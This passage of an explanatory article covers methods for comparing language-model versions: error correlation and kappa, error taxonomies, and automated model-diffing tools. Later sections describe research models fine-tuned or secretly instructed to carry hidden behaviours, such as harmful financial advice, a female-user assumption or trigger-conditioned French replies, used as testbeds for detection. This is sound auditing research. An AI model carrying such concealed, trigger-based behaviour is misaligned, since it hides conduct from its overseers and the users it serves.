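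Across 703 pairs of models and ten benchmarks, pairs whose writing differed more gave fewer identical wrong answers. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity of meaning in the responses. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval for the individual benchmark excluded zero on only four. The chance-corrected score was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote most differently.

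The effect is consistent but small, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. Its size and direction also depend on the statistical choices. When the researchers adjusted only for accuracy, the correlation was −0.148. Without the correction from the scrambled texts, it reversed to +0.101. A simpler, linear adjustment for accuracy reduced it to −0.026, although Tieman and Markou argue that the data support the rank-based adjustment they chose.

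Tieman and Markou say that their measure is a relation between outputs and doesn't recover any neural computation, although the paper's title refers to the process that generates the text. They add that the measure may reflect the weights, the later stages of training, the prompts or the way the models sample their answers. So the result shows that the writing of two models contains some information about whether they will fail together, but it doesn't explain why they do.

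### Can one strategy fail on different questions?

Geirhos and colleagues claim that a kappa of zero, which means two models fail on the same questions only as often as chance predicts, always means the models use different strategies. If that were so, a tester could prove from outputs alone that an update had changed a language model's algorithm.

Two versions can use the same algorithm and still fail on different questions. Suppose both add numbers column by column, looking up each pair of digits in a stored table, but one table has a wrong entry for 7 + 8 and the other has a wrong entry for 6 + 9. They would both fail only on sums that contain both pairs. Similarly, two versions might both decide which of two rivers is longer by recalling their lengths and comparing them, but each would fail where its own stored lengths were wrong. An update that only replaced stored facts could therefore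 move most of the errors to new questions.

If the stored facts counted as part of the strategy, nearly every new version of a language model would have a new strategy, because retraining almost always changes some of what the model has stored. There would then be little left to learn from studying errors.

Random sampling causes the same problem. Kübler and colleagues got a 20% difference between runs from sampling alone. Two equally accurate and independent runs differ on at most 50% of items, so kappa is at most 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, even though the model hasn't changed.

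The claim is more plausible for Geirhos and colleagues' experiment. People's answers vary too, yet the kappa between people was still 0.331, so noise can't easily explain why the kappa between people and networks was so much lower. But people and networks also learned from very different images, so the low kappa could come from either a different way of seeing or different experience.

### Why unlike systems fail together

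Shared errors are also weak evidence of a shared strategy, partly because some questions are harder than others for almost everyone. Two models that work in completely different ways could both get 900 easy questions right and each have an independent 50% chance on each of the other 100. Both would score about 95%, and about 25 of their 50 errors would coincide, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. Kappa would be 0.47, even though the models have only the hard questions in common.

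Difficulty also affects the kind of error. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) examined how people classified images under 65 conditions, such as different levels of blur, noise or low contrast. They grouped the conditions by how much each reduced people's accuracy. People confused categories in more similar ways within a level of difficulty than between levels, by 0.60 standard deviations. When the conditions were grouped by type of distortion instead, the difference was only 0.16. When the images were so distorted that people could only guess, people's consistency with one another dropped sharply. This fits the explanation that shared difficulty produces shared errors, because that can happen only if some images are easier than others.

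A tester can reduce this problem by comparing versions only on items of similar difficulty. When Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly, similarity stayed about the same across the groups, with a slight rise among the hardest questions. They conclude that difficulty isn't the main reason better models make more similar mistakes.

Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers in the key are wrong, and two versions both give the true answer to all 20, so the test marks them both wrong. If each version also makes 30 real errors, unrelated to the other's, its measured accuracy is 95% and kappa is about 0.39. If each makes only 10 real errors, kappa rises to about 0.66. So as models improve, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors and raise kappa. Measures that compare the wrong answers can't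 remove this effect by themselves, because both versions give the same "wrong" answer. A mislabelled question would also tend to be among the hardest in an analysis like Goel and colleagues', since accurate models would seem to fail it. Researchers can reduce the problem by checking by hand the questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key.

Shared training data is a third cause. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon3 models. One was a transformer, the design behind most language models, and the other was a Mamba model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Before instruction tuning, CAPA was 0.062 between these two models, while the Falcon transformer scored 0.042 with Llama 3.1 and 0.024 with Mistral, both transformers from other developers. So the two Falcon models made slightly more similar mistakes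 than the transformer pairs did, despite their different architectures. After instruction tuning the order reversed, with 0.111 for the two Falcon models and 0.173 and 0.158 for the other pairs. Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, but all of these values are low and come from only a few models.

### Two training runs with different random seeds

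To interpret a kappa of 0.6 between two versions, a tester needs to compare it with the kappa between two training runs of the old version that differ only in their random seed. The seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. The data, architecture and training method stay the same, so kappa between the two runs shows how much the errors change because of the seed alone. If kappa between the old and new versions is clearly lower, after allowing for any change in accuracy, the update has changed the errors more than retraining would, though new training data alone could cause this.

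Yan and colleagues trained two image classifiers from different starting weights. Given their accuracy, if the two made errors independently, exactly one of them would be wrong on 34% of the images. They disagreed on only 10.4%, so kappa was about 0.69. The true value is higher if the 10.4% includes images that both networks got wrong in different ways.

For language models, the closest thing to a comparison of seeds is a side experiment by Goel and colleagues. They fine-tuned two copies of each model to choose between two options, each copy on a different random half of the training examples, and the copies disagreed on 10% to 11% of the answers. The smaller models averaged 79% accuracy and the larger ones 86%, which implies a kappa of very roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This isn't a pure comparison of seeds, because the training examples differed. Both copies also started from the same pretrained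 model, so the figure doesn't include any random variation from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found a kappa of 0.711 between the image networks CORnet-S and ResNet-50, and 0.793 between the networks with 121 and 18 layers. Both are higher than the 0.69 for two networks of the same design. The images were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing a network's architecture may affect which images it gets wrong no more than changing its seed does. A high kappa also doesn't show that two networks work the same way internally. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks with the same design but different seeds often differ substantially inside.

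## Do the wrong answers themselves differ in kind?

Two versions can fail on the same questions and still give different kinds of wrong answers. A tester can sort each version's errors into types and compare their error composition, which is the share of errors of each type. If one version makes 100 errors, 30 of them miscalculations, and the next makes 50 errors, 15 of them miscalculations, the share of miscalculations is 30% for both, even though the total has halved.

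The result depends on how the tester defines the types of error. A tester can take them from a theory that predicts particular wrong answers, build them from errors that models have already made, or look for a short program that makes the same mistake as the model.

### Errors that a theory predicts

The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning, which the philosopher Philipp Koralus and colleagues developed, predicts when people will draw a false conclusion and what that conclusion will be. ("Erotetic" means "to do with questions".) One of its examples has two premises:

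1. Either Mary has an ace and someone else has a king, or John has a queen and someone else has a jack.
2. Sally has a king.

It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack. But in an earlier experiment, 60% of people said it does follow.

According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question about which of two situations is real. When they learn that Sally has a king, they take this as an answer. The situation with Mary's ace also includes a king, so they keep that one, drop the other, and conclude that Mary has an ace. People can avoid the mistake by asking a further question that brings the dropped situation back, such as what would be true if John had a queen.

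Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether language models make the errors that this theory predicts. Using a software version of the theory, they generated 383 problems for which it predicts a fallacy. They dressed these up as stories, for example about an alchemist who finds that "cosmic dust" is transmuting. They asked 38 models what followed, if anything, and told them that possibly nothing did. Another language model translated each answer into logical notation without seeing the premises. Software then checked whether the answer followed from the premises and, if not, whether the theory had predicted it. For each model, the researchers calculated

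fallacy share = wrong answers that the theory predicts / all wrong answers

They compared this share with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Higher-rated models tended to have higher fallacy shares, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.027). The average model got 40.6% of the problems right, and the correlation between rating and correctness was almost exactly zero. So the mix of errors can differ between models in ways that accuracy doesn't show.

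But the correlation is weak. It accounts for about 13% of the variation in ranks, and a standard approximation puts its 95% interval at roughly 0.05 to 0.6. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent, and 22 of the 38 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The published test results also imply that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave only two predicted fallacies, so one or two answers could noticeably change its share. Two other measures of capability gave stronger correlations, 0.49 for estimated training compute and 0.80 for scores on a set of benchmarks, but the researchers had compute estimates for only 19 models and benchmark scores for only nine.

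If correctness stays flat while fallacies make up a growing share of the errors, stronger models should produce more fallacies in total, but Richardson and colleagues found no significant rise. This suggests that any effect is small. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the study doesn't show whether the pattern continues in newer ones.

Stronger models may also state their conclusions more clearly. If a weak model and a strong one both drop the situation with John's queen, but the weak one adds a muddled claim, only the strong one's answer may match the prediction. Richardson and colleagues suggest two other explanations: stronger models may have trained on more human reasoning that contains fallacies, or later stages of training may make models reason more alike. They say their results don't support any claim about mechanism.

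The theory also predicts that the order of the premises matters. If people learn about Sally's king first, they aren't yet choosing between two situations, so they are less likely to drop one. When the researchers reversed the premises, between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies became correct answers, depending on the model. The researchers counted the change as significant for 27 of the 38 models. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect within each model.

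But the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of those answers would probably have changed even if the researchers had repeated the question in its original order, since models often vary from run to run. The published statistics are also consistent with a test that subtracted the fallacies that disappeared after the reversal but didn't add any new ones it caused. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, they match a fall from 26 fallacies to 3. Both problems would make the effect look larger than it is.

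A theory-based error type is useful because the researcher defines it before seeing the errors, as with the intuitive wrong answers that GPT-3 gave to trick questions. But it leaves all other errors in one undivided group, so two model versions with the same share of errors of that type could differ completely in the rest.

### Categories built from the errors

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the errors instead. ErrorMap is a method for sorting errors, and ErrorAtlas is the set of categories that came from applying it to 83 models and 35 datasets.

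The method uses a language model as an analyst. For each wrong answer, the analyst receives the question, the reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against each point, finds the first major error and writes a short free-form label for it. The analyst then reads the labels in batches. It proposes categories after the first batch, revises them after each later one, and then assigns every label to a category. It can repeat the process within a category to create subcategories.

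For ErrorAtlas, the researchers sampled about a tenth of each model's failures, roughly 7,000 in all, and derived 17 categories of error. The most common was "missing required element" (15.6%), in which the answer leaves out something the question asked for. "Specification misinterpretation" made up 11.5% and "logical reasoning error" 9.1%.

The categories can overlap. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c for which a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. Its working included all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1, but its final answer gave only one. The analyst labelled this "incomplete solution set", and the researchers present it as an example of an incomplete response. But the model also stopped searching before ruling out every other solution, so "incomplete reasoning", another of the 17 categories, would fit too.

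Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used the categories to compare Gemini 1.5 Flash with the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro. Pro scored 4.8% higher on average and made far fewer errors of computation and incomplete reasoning. The two models belong to the same generation, but the same method would work for successive releases.

The comparison uses the number of errors in each category, though, and a better model will usually make fewer errors of most types. Suppose Flash made 200 errors, 60 of them in computation, and Pro made 160, 48 of them in computation. Pro would have made 12 fewer computation errors, but computation would account for 30% of each model's errors. To show a difference in kind, the researchers would need to show that computation errors fell by a larger percentage than other errors.

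#### Can a language model label errors reliably?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the labels mainly with a second language model, which accepted about 91% of the analyses of individual errors. In another check, they gave the model an error, its assigned category and a randomly chosen alternative. The model chose the assigned category 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This test was easy, because a random alternative to "computation error" might be "inappropriate refusal", so the result is only weak evidence that the analyst can tell "logical reasoning error" from "incomplete reasoning".

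Rewording the analyst's instructions produced a more worrying result. The researchers read 100 pairs of labels, where each pair described the same error but came from different wordings of the instructions. In 25 pairs, the labels named different errors. Most of the other pairs differed only in how specific the labels were.

The categories were more stable. A rerun with new wording and a larger sample reproduced 88% of the original 17. A smaller analyst model with half the original sample found only 52% of them, but it found most of the common ones. The results for GPT-4o also resembled a manual analysis of its errors on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice set that Cacioli used. This resemblance supports the overall proportions, but it doesn't show that the analyst model labelled individual errors correctly.

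Random mislabelling tends to hide differences between versions. Suppose there are only two types of error, and the first makes up 40% of the old version's errors and 60% of the new one's. If the analyst mislabels a quarter of each type as the other, the measured shares of the first type will be 45% and 55%, which halves the difference.

Mislabelling can also create differences if the analyst treats the two versions unequally. A new version that writes shorter explanations may get more "incomplete reasoning" labels, even if it makes the same mistakes as the old one. The analyst can reduce this risk by hiding which version wrote each answer and having people label a sample from both, although people may also notice the difference in style.

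### Programs that make the same mistake

A program gives one exact answer, so anyone can run it and check whether it gives the same wrong answer as the model, which isn't possible with a label such as "logical reasoning error". LeGris and colleagues looked for such programs for grid puzzles, similar to the bugs Brown and Burton used to explain errors in subtraction.

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a set of 800 tasks with coloured grids. In one task, the rule is to turn every shape blue except the least common one, which turns red. People's most common wrong answer fits a different rule, in which the rightmost shape turns red. That rule works for the first two of the task's three examples but not the third.

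LeGris and colleagues found such rules in four steps:

1. They started from a reference program that solves the task correctly. Its language has 160 basic functions for working with grids, such as rotating a grid or finding its most common colour. People had already written programs for 400 of the tasks.
2. They showed a language model the task, the reference program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would give that answer. It made 15 attempts, five each with a limit of two, four and eight changed lines.
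3. They removed any lines that no longer affected the result and ran each edited program on the test grid.
4. They kept the programs whose output matched the wrong answer. For grids of ten or more cells, they allowed up to two cells to differ.

In the example, the edit replaces the instruction that picks the least common shape with one that picks the rightmost shape. The language model may suggest any edit, but a bad suggestion does no harm because its output won't match.

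Without the two-cell allowance, the method covers 42.7% of people's wrong answers instead of 49.1%. The researchers had already removed blank answers, copies of the example grids, and answers within two cells of being correct, so both figures leave out obvious slips.

A search through every possible change to a single line, nearly 17 million programs, matched only 25.8% of people's errors on the 400 tasks with human-written programs. The language model's edits matched about 52% of the same errors, so many wrong answers need more than one change. The 52% match rate is hard to judge because, with enough freedom to edit, the method might also find programs for grids that nobody produced by following a rule. Testing it on such grids would show how often that happens.

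#### Are the faulty rules simpler?

The matching programs tend to be shorter than the correct ones, which suggests that people settle for simpler rules. However, the method favours short programs, because an edit can replace a line or make other lines unnecessary but can't add lines.

LeGris and colleagues measured this bias by running the same procedure on correct answers. On the tasks with human-written programs, the edited programs that gave correct answers were 5.2% shorter than the originals, while those that reproduced people's errors were 19.1% shorter. The method's bias doesn't explain the difference of 13.9 percentage points.

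The control doesn't help with errors that are more complicated than the correct rule, because the method will often miss them. If a new version started to overcomplicate its answers, a tester might see only a fall in the share of errors that the programs cover.

### One model at three levels of effort

LeGris and colleagues also sorted the programs into types, again with a language model. The most common type was attribute misselection, in which the solver applies the right operation but bases it on the wrong property or value, such as choosing the rightmost shape instead of the least common one. This type made up 45.2% of the human errors that programs could reproduce. Other types included leaving out a step and applying the wrong transformation, such as a reflection where the rule needs a rotation. Another 22.3% were unclassifiable, meaning the faulty program had no recognisable relation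 to the correct one.

The researchers then tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model whose reasoning effort can be set to low, medium or high. The setting controls how much the model writes in its chain of thought before it answers. The model answered each of the 400 tasks ten times at each level.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.0% | 51.0% | 72.3% |
| Wrong answers that a program reproduced | 62.8% | 59.3% | 54.4% |
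| Extra shortening compared with the control* | 29.3% | 23.3% | 18.6% |
| Attribute misselection* | 42.6% | 49.1% | 61.6% |
| Unclassifiable, all tasks | 33.4% | 22.8% | 9.7% |

*On the 56 tasks where people and every tested model setting made at least one error that a program could reproduce.

As effort rose, the model's faulty rules became less simplified, and attribute misselection went from 43% to 49% to 62% of the errors. The weights were the same throughout, but if OpenAI had released the low and high settings as two versions, a tester could easily have concluded that the new version reasoned differently. A change in the mix of errors doesn't show that anyone has retrained the model, let alone that training gave it a new mechanism, because the developer may only have let it write for longer.

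The rise from low to high effort is probably not due to chance. With 206 distinct errors at low effort and 128 at high effort, the 19-point difference is more than three times its standard error by a simple binomial calculation. The difference between low and medium effort is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it is much less certain.

It is less clear that attribute misselection itself became more typical of the model's reasoning. Most of the rise in its share of all errors came from a sharp fall in unclassifiable errors, which increased the shares of the other types. Across all tasks, the published figures imply that attribute misselection made up about 57% of classifiable errors at low effort, 59% at medium and 65% at high.

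The number of attribute misselections fell as effort increased, but the number of other mistakes fell faster. Multiplying the shares by the number of wrong answers that programs reproduced gives about 600 misselections at low effort, 470 at medium and 210 at high. Testers should report numbers as well as shares, because "62% of errors" can sound as if the problem got worse.

The analysis also leaves out responses that contained no valid grid, which were much more common at high effort. They made up 411 of the 1,153 wrong responses (36%) at that setting, in some cases because the model hadn't finished within its limit of 65,536 tokens. At low effort, they made up only 60 of 3,119 (2%). LeGris and colleagues counted these responses as wrong when calculating accuracy but couldn't fit programs to them.

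### The selection trap

Error composition can also change because a better version no longer fails on easy items. Suppose a test contains easy and hard word problems, and models make two types of error, slips in calculation and misreadings of the problem. On easy problems, 80% of errors are slips. On hard ones, 80% are misreadings. A new version makes far fewer errors on the easy problems and exactly the same errors as before on the hard ones:

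| | Old version: slips | Old version: misreadings | New version: slips | New version: misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 48 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Hard problems | 8 | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| All problems | 56 | 44 | 16 | 34 |

Misreadings rose from 44% of all errors to 68% only because a larger share of the remaining errors came from hard problems. Both types of error fell by the same proportion on easy problems, slips from 48 to 8 and misreadings from 12 to 2, and neither changed on hard ones. The rise is therefore not evidence that the new version has overcome its slips but still has trouble reading.

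The trap works only if the type of error depends on the item, and there is evidence that it often does. In the image experiments that Xu and colleagues analysed, people's confusions depended on how difficult the images were. LeGris and colleagues found a similar pattern in the grid puzzles, where people's faulty rules were about 6% shorter than the correct one for a task with a seven-line reference program and about 16% shorter for a task with 28 lines. A solver who came to fail only on tasks with longer rules would therefore seem to simplify more than before, even if the solver's approach to each task had not changed.

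This is why the comparison between effort levels uses only the 56 shared tasks, where every setting has some errors to compare. GPT-OSS-120B gave wrong answers on 344 of the 400 tasks at low effort and on 173 at high effort. Comparing only the full sets of errors would have included many low-effort errors on tasks that the model could solve with more effort.

The published figures imply that attribute misselection rose by 21 points across all tasks, from about 38% at low effort to 59% at high effort, compared with 19 points on the shared tasks. The selection of tasks therefore seems to explain only a small part of the change.

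Restricting the comparison to shared tasks only partly solves the problem. If the model fails on one of these tasks nine times out of ten at low effort and once out of ten at high effort, that task still counts for more in the low-effort results. To correct for this, a tester could calculate the mix of error types for each task and then average the tasks equally. The restriction also discards most of the data and keeps the tasks that were hard in every condition, so the result may not apply to easier ones.

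Comparing two versions is easier, because the tester needs only the items that both get wrong. In the word-problem example, the new version made the same errors on the hard problems, so the items both got wrong would be enough to show that misreadings made up 80% of the errors for both versions.

Richardson and colleagues' study may have a milder form of this problem. All 38 models answered the same problems, and stronger models were no more accurate, so their errors weren't simply confined to the hardest problems. But they may still have failed on different problems from weaker models, including more of those where the predicted fallacy is especially likely. Comparing fallacy shares on problems that both a strong and a weak model got wrong would help check this.

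### More than one program for the same error

The type of an error can be ambiguous even on a single task, because several programs may produce the same wrong grid. On the 56 shared tasks, the researchers found an average of more than four programs for each of GPT-OSS-120B's errors, at every level of effort.

These programs may also belong to different types. One task asks the solver to expand single cells into three-by-three squares of a new colour. Suppose the answer has the right squares, but each centre keeps its old colour. The solver may have recoloured only the cells around the centre, which counts as applying the right operation to too small an area. Or they may have drawn the outline of the square and forgotten to fill it in, which counts as leaving out a step. Both errors produce the same grid. Researchers who look inside a model face a similar problem, because several different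 circuits can fit one behaviour.

LeGris and colleagues measured how much this matters by creating 148 errors of known types and running the whole method on them. With up to three edits allowed, the method found a matching program for all but one error. But it recovered the exact program they had used only about 62% to 65% of the time, depending on the edit limit. It assigned the correct type to 76% of the errors. This rose to 85% when the language model was given the true program, so some of the mistakes came from labelling and others from finding a different program.

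Repeating the labelling wouldn't fix this. The language model's repeated labels for these programs matched about 95% of the time, so many of its mistakes were consistent. The test was also easier than the real task, because 124 of the 148 errors needed only one changed line, while people's errors needed nearly three on average.

About a quarter of the type labels were wrong even under these conditions, so small differences between two versions in the mix of error types are weak evidence that the versions really differ. The fall in unclassifiable errors from 33% to 10% is probably too large for labelling mistakes to explain fully, unless the language model was much worse at labelling errors from one setting than from another.

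A tester can avoid the categories by comparing the programs directly. LeGris and colleagues counted which functions each faulty program added or removed, then trained classifiers to distinguish human from machine errors using these counts. Given one human and one machine error from the same new task, the classifiers identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Machine errors more often added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often skipped a single drawing or recolouring step.

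For GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, the figure was 74% to 77%. At high effort it was 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than guessing. This may mean its errors became more like people's. But the classifiers had only 236 high-effort errors to learn from, compared with 991 at low effort, so they may have had too little data to find a difference.

The same test would work for two versions of a model. If a classifier could tell their errors apart within the same task, the tester would know that the errors differed in kind without having to name the kinds. The tester would still need to check that a classifier couldn't tell apart errors from two effort settings of the old version equally well.

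## Can an automated search find differences nobody thought to test for?

A benchmark can only show differences that its designers thought to test for. If a new version of a model has started to invent court cases, but its developer tests it only on mathematics and code, the scores won't show it. Sorting errors into types doesn't solve this, because the errors still come from questions that somebody chose.

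Several research groups have tried to automate the search for unexpected differences. They call this model diffing, after the diff tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. Typically, both versions answer the same large set of prompts, and a language model proposes descriptions of how the answers differ, such as "the new version gives shorter answers". A judge, usually another language model, then checks each proposal on new prompts, because a comparison of thousands of answers will turn up some patterns by chance.

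In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) measured how much such a description can capture. They trained pairs of small classifiers on, for example, blood donation data. The two classifiers in each pair had accuracies within five points of each other but disagreed on 15% to 30% of cases. One language model saw a sample of both classifiers' answers and described how they differed. Another then used this description and one classifier's answers to new cases to predict the other classifier's answers.

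Decision trees classify a case through a series of simple questions. For the trees on the blood donation data, the best descriptions led to correct predictions for 70% of the cases where the trees disagreed and 83% of those where they agreed, or about 80% overall. These trees disagreed on only 20% to 25% of cases, so copying the first tree's answers would have been right 75% to 80% of the time. The descriptions still contained real information, because copying gets every disagreement wrong. When the language model could also read the trees' rules, the figures rose to 75% and 94%, or about 90% overall, which is clearly better than copying.

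Telling the language model what type of classifier it was describing made almost no difference. The method also worked when Doda and colleagues corrupted part of one classifier's training data instead of altering the classifier directly. A description can therefore predict answers fairly well without showing how the classifiers work or why they differ.

### Words that one model predicts better

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared how well pairs of language models predict existing text. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each of about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and academic papers. A third model, Longformer, turned each word and its context into a list of 768 numbers. Tjuatja and Neubig added the two probabilities to this list, scaled up so that the other numbers wouldn't outweigh them, and fed the result to a sparse autoencoder.

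A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each list of numbers it receives by combining only a few patterns, called features, from a large set. This restriction tends to make each feature correspond to a recognisable kind of input.

In BehaviorBox, each feature picks out a group of words in similar contexts. The researchers kept a group only if the two models' probabilities for its words typically differed by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7. A language model then labelled the groups, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad labels.

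Few people would think to write a test for two of the groups. One contained the word "were" in phrases such as "if you were". The other contained "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", which the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 predicted better than an OLMo 2 model of the same size.

The method also found differences that an overall score would hide. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 predicted the text almost equally well overall, yet comparing them produced more groups than comparing two sizes of the same model or a base model with its chat version. The smaller Llama 2 chat model was much worse than its base model overall but better on 17 of the 26 groups the method found.

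Tjuatja and Neubig drew the groups from the same text they used to train the autoencoder, so some may not generalize to new text. As a partial check, they let the two larger models write freely and counted eight strings that the groups had suggested. Six appeared significantly more often in the writing of the model that had predicted them better. "Morrow" didn't appear in the 500 texts from either model, but in a sample of 5,000 it appeared 20 times in Llama's writing and never in OLMo's.

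### Searching the answers to real requests

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of searching models' answers for differences. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 requests from real chatbot conversations.

In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis. The method drops a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

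In the sparse-autoencoder method, a separate model, Llama 3.3, processes all the answers, and an autoencoder breaks Llama's activations into features. Features that appear much more often in one model's answers become hypotheses about how the models differ. The activations show how Llama 3.3 represents the text, not how the compared models produced it. Neither method uses the internals of the models it compares, so both work on models whose weights are secret.

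Kempf and colleagues used five criteria to assess the hypotheses:

- **Frequency** is the share of 500 new prompts on which a judge model finds that the behaviour applies more to one answer than the other.
- **Accuracy** is how often, on those prompts, the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names. The judge doesn't know which model that is, so guessing would give 50%.
- **Interestingness** is a rating by three language models of how valuable the difference would be to know about if it were real.
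- **Abstraction level** is a rating of whether the hypothesis concerns details such as punctuation or broader behaviour.
- **Acceptance rate** is the share of hypotheses that the judge accepts on the original prompts.

Two of the three model pairs compared an open-weight model with a copy that researchers had fine-tuned to behave in a particular way. One was a Qwen 2.5 model trained on risky financial advice, and the other was a Gemma 2 model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair consisted of two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable version and a later preview. The language-model method's hypotheses included these:

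| Model | Proposed difference from the other model in its pair | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | Confidently states false or made-up information | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini preview | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
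| Gemini preview | Uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The harmful advice shows why frequency and accuracy need separate figures. It appeared on about 17 of the 500 prompts, but it always came from the fine-tuned model. A single score combining them could make the advice look no more important than a slight difference that appears on every prompt.

The two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The judge usually accepted more of the language-model method's hypotheses, which were more abstract. For example, that method found that the Gemini preview used more tables, while the sparse-autoencoder method found more of the vertical bars and hyphens used to draw them. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this difference by counting tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

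For the fine-tuned models, the hypotheses from both methods had an average accuracy above 87%. Accuracy was lower for the two Gemini releases, the only pair that was an ordinary update, at 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the sparse-autoencoder method.

The finding about false information also needs more checking than the one about tables, because the judge's instructions ruled out using outside knowledge. That makes a false statement hard to recognise unless the prompt or the answer shows that it is false.

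Both methods missed the behaviour that researchers had trained into Gemma, which was to assume that the user is female. The fine-tuned model made this assumption when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 requests seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those, fewer than 7% of either model's answers made the assumption. A search may therefore miss a real difference because its prompts rarely bring it out.

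A difference between two models that rarely affects their answers may still show up in the probabilities they give to tokens. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a model and its fine-tuned copy on ordinary web text and looked for the tokens whose scores had risen most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. In models with planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases without looking for any specific one. But its output is a list of tokens, so someone still has to work out what behaviour they reflect.

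### An agent that writes its own prompts

Another way to find rare behaviour is to let a language-model agent choose the prompts. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind described such an agent in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The agent has ten turns to send prompts to both models, and can request up to five answers at a time from each. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ.

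To test the agent, the team planted known differences by comparing a model with a copy that received a hidden instruction only when the prompt met some condition, such as mentioning an animal or being under 30 words long. The instruction might tell the copy to reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British spelling. The agent got half a point for identifying the right condition and half for the right behaviour, with partial credit for a narrower version of either.

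The agent often identified the planted difference fully or partly. In one run, it earned full marks for reporting that the copy answered in French when an English prompt was shorter than about 175 characters. It was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. When the team planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, the agent almost always did better than a similar agent that could see only the altered model.

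The team also had the agent compare a model with itself, so any difference it reported would be false. They say false findings were generally rare, and they expect that having a separate agent check each finding would reduce them substantially. Such checks matter because, with only five answers in each set, differences can arise by chance. If a model uses some phrase in half its answers, the phrase will appear in all five answers in one set and none in the other about once in 500 comparisons. An agent that compares hundreds of details could easily find such a difference.

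The team then ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models. Another language model picked out the most interesting findings, which held up when the team spot-checked them. When asked for a fast program to calculate Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used one algorithm (matrix exponentiation) and Gemini 3 Pro used another (fast doubling). This difference in the programs they write doesn't show that the two models use different algorithms to produce their answers.

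In one case, the agent gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash a two-line Python function whose second line lacked the necessary indentation. Gemini 3 Flash identified the mistake, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reported no error. According to the agent, the older model treated the line break as a space, which would turn the code into a valid single line. This resembles one of Brown and Burton's subtraction bugs, but the older model might have read the line break correctly and overlooked the missing indentation.

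The agent also failed to find that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumed a female user. It found other differences, including shorter answers with less formatting, which the team confirmed in spot checks. The team attributes this failure to the fine-tuned model, because the training changed much more than the intended behaviour and some of those side effects were easier to notice than the assumption.

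### A search that reads the internals

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a search that reads the internals of the models it compares. Jiralerspong and Bricken explain how it works in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). They gave two models the same text and recorded the activations in their middle layers. They then trained a modified sparse autoencoder to rebuild both models' activations from three sets of features: those that both models could use, those for the first model only, and those for the second only.

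Researchers compared models from different companies rather than successive versions. They found a feature related to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one related to American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one related to refusing to reproduce copyrighted material in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They repeated the search five times and found the Communist Party feature every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times.

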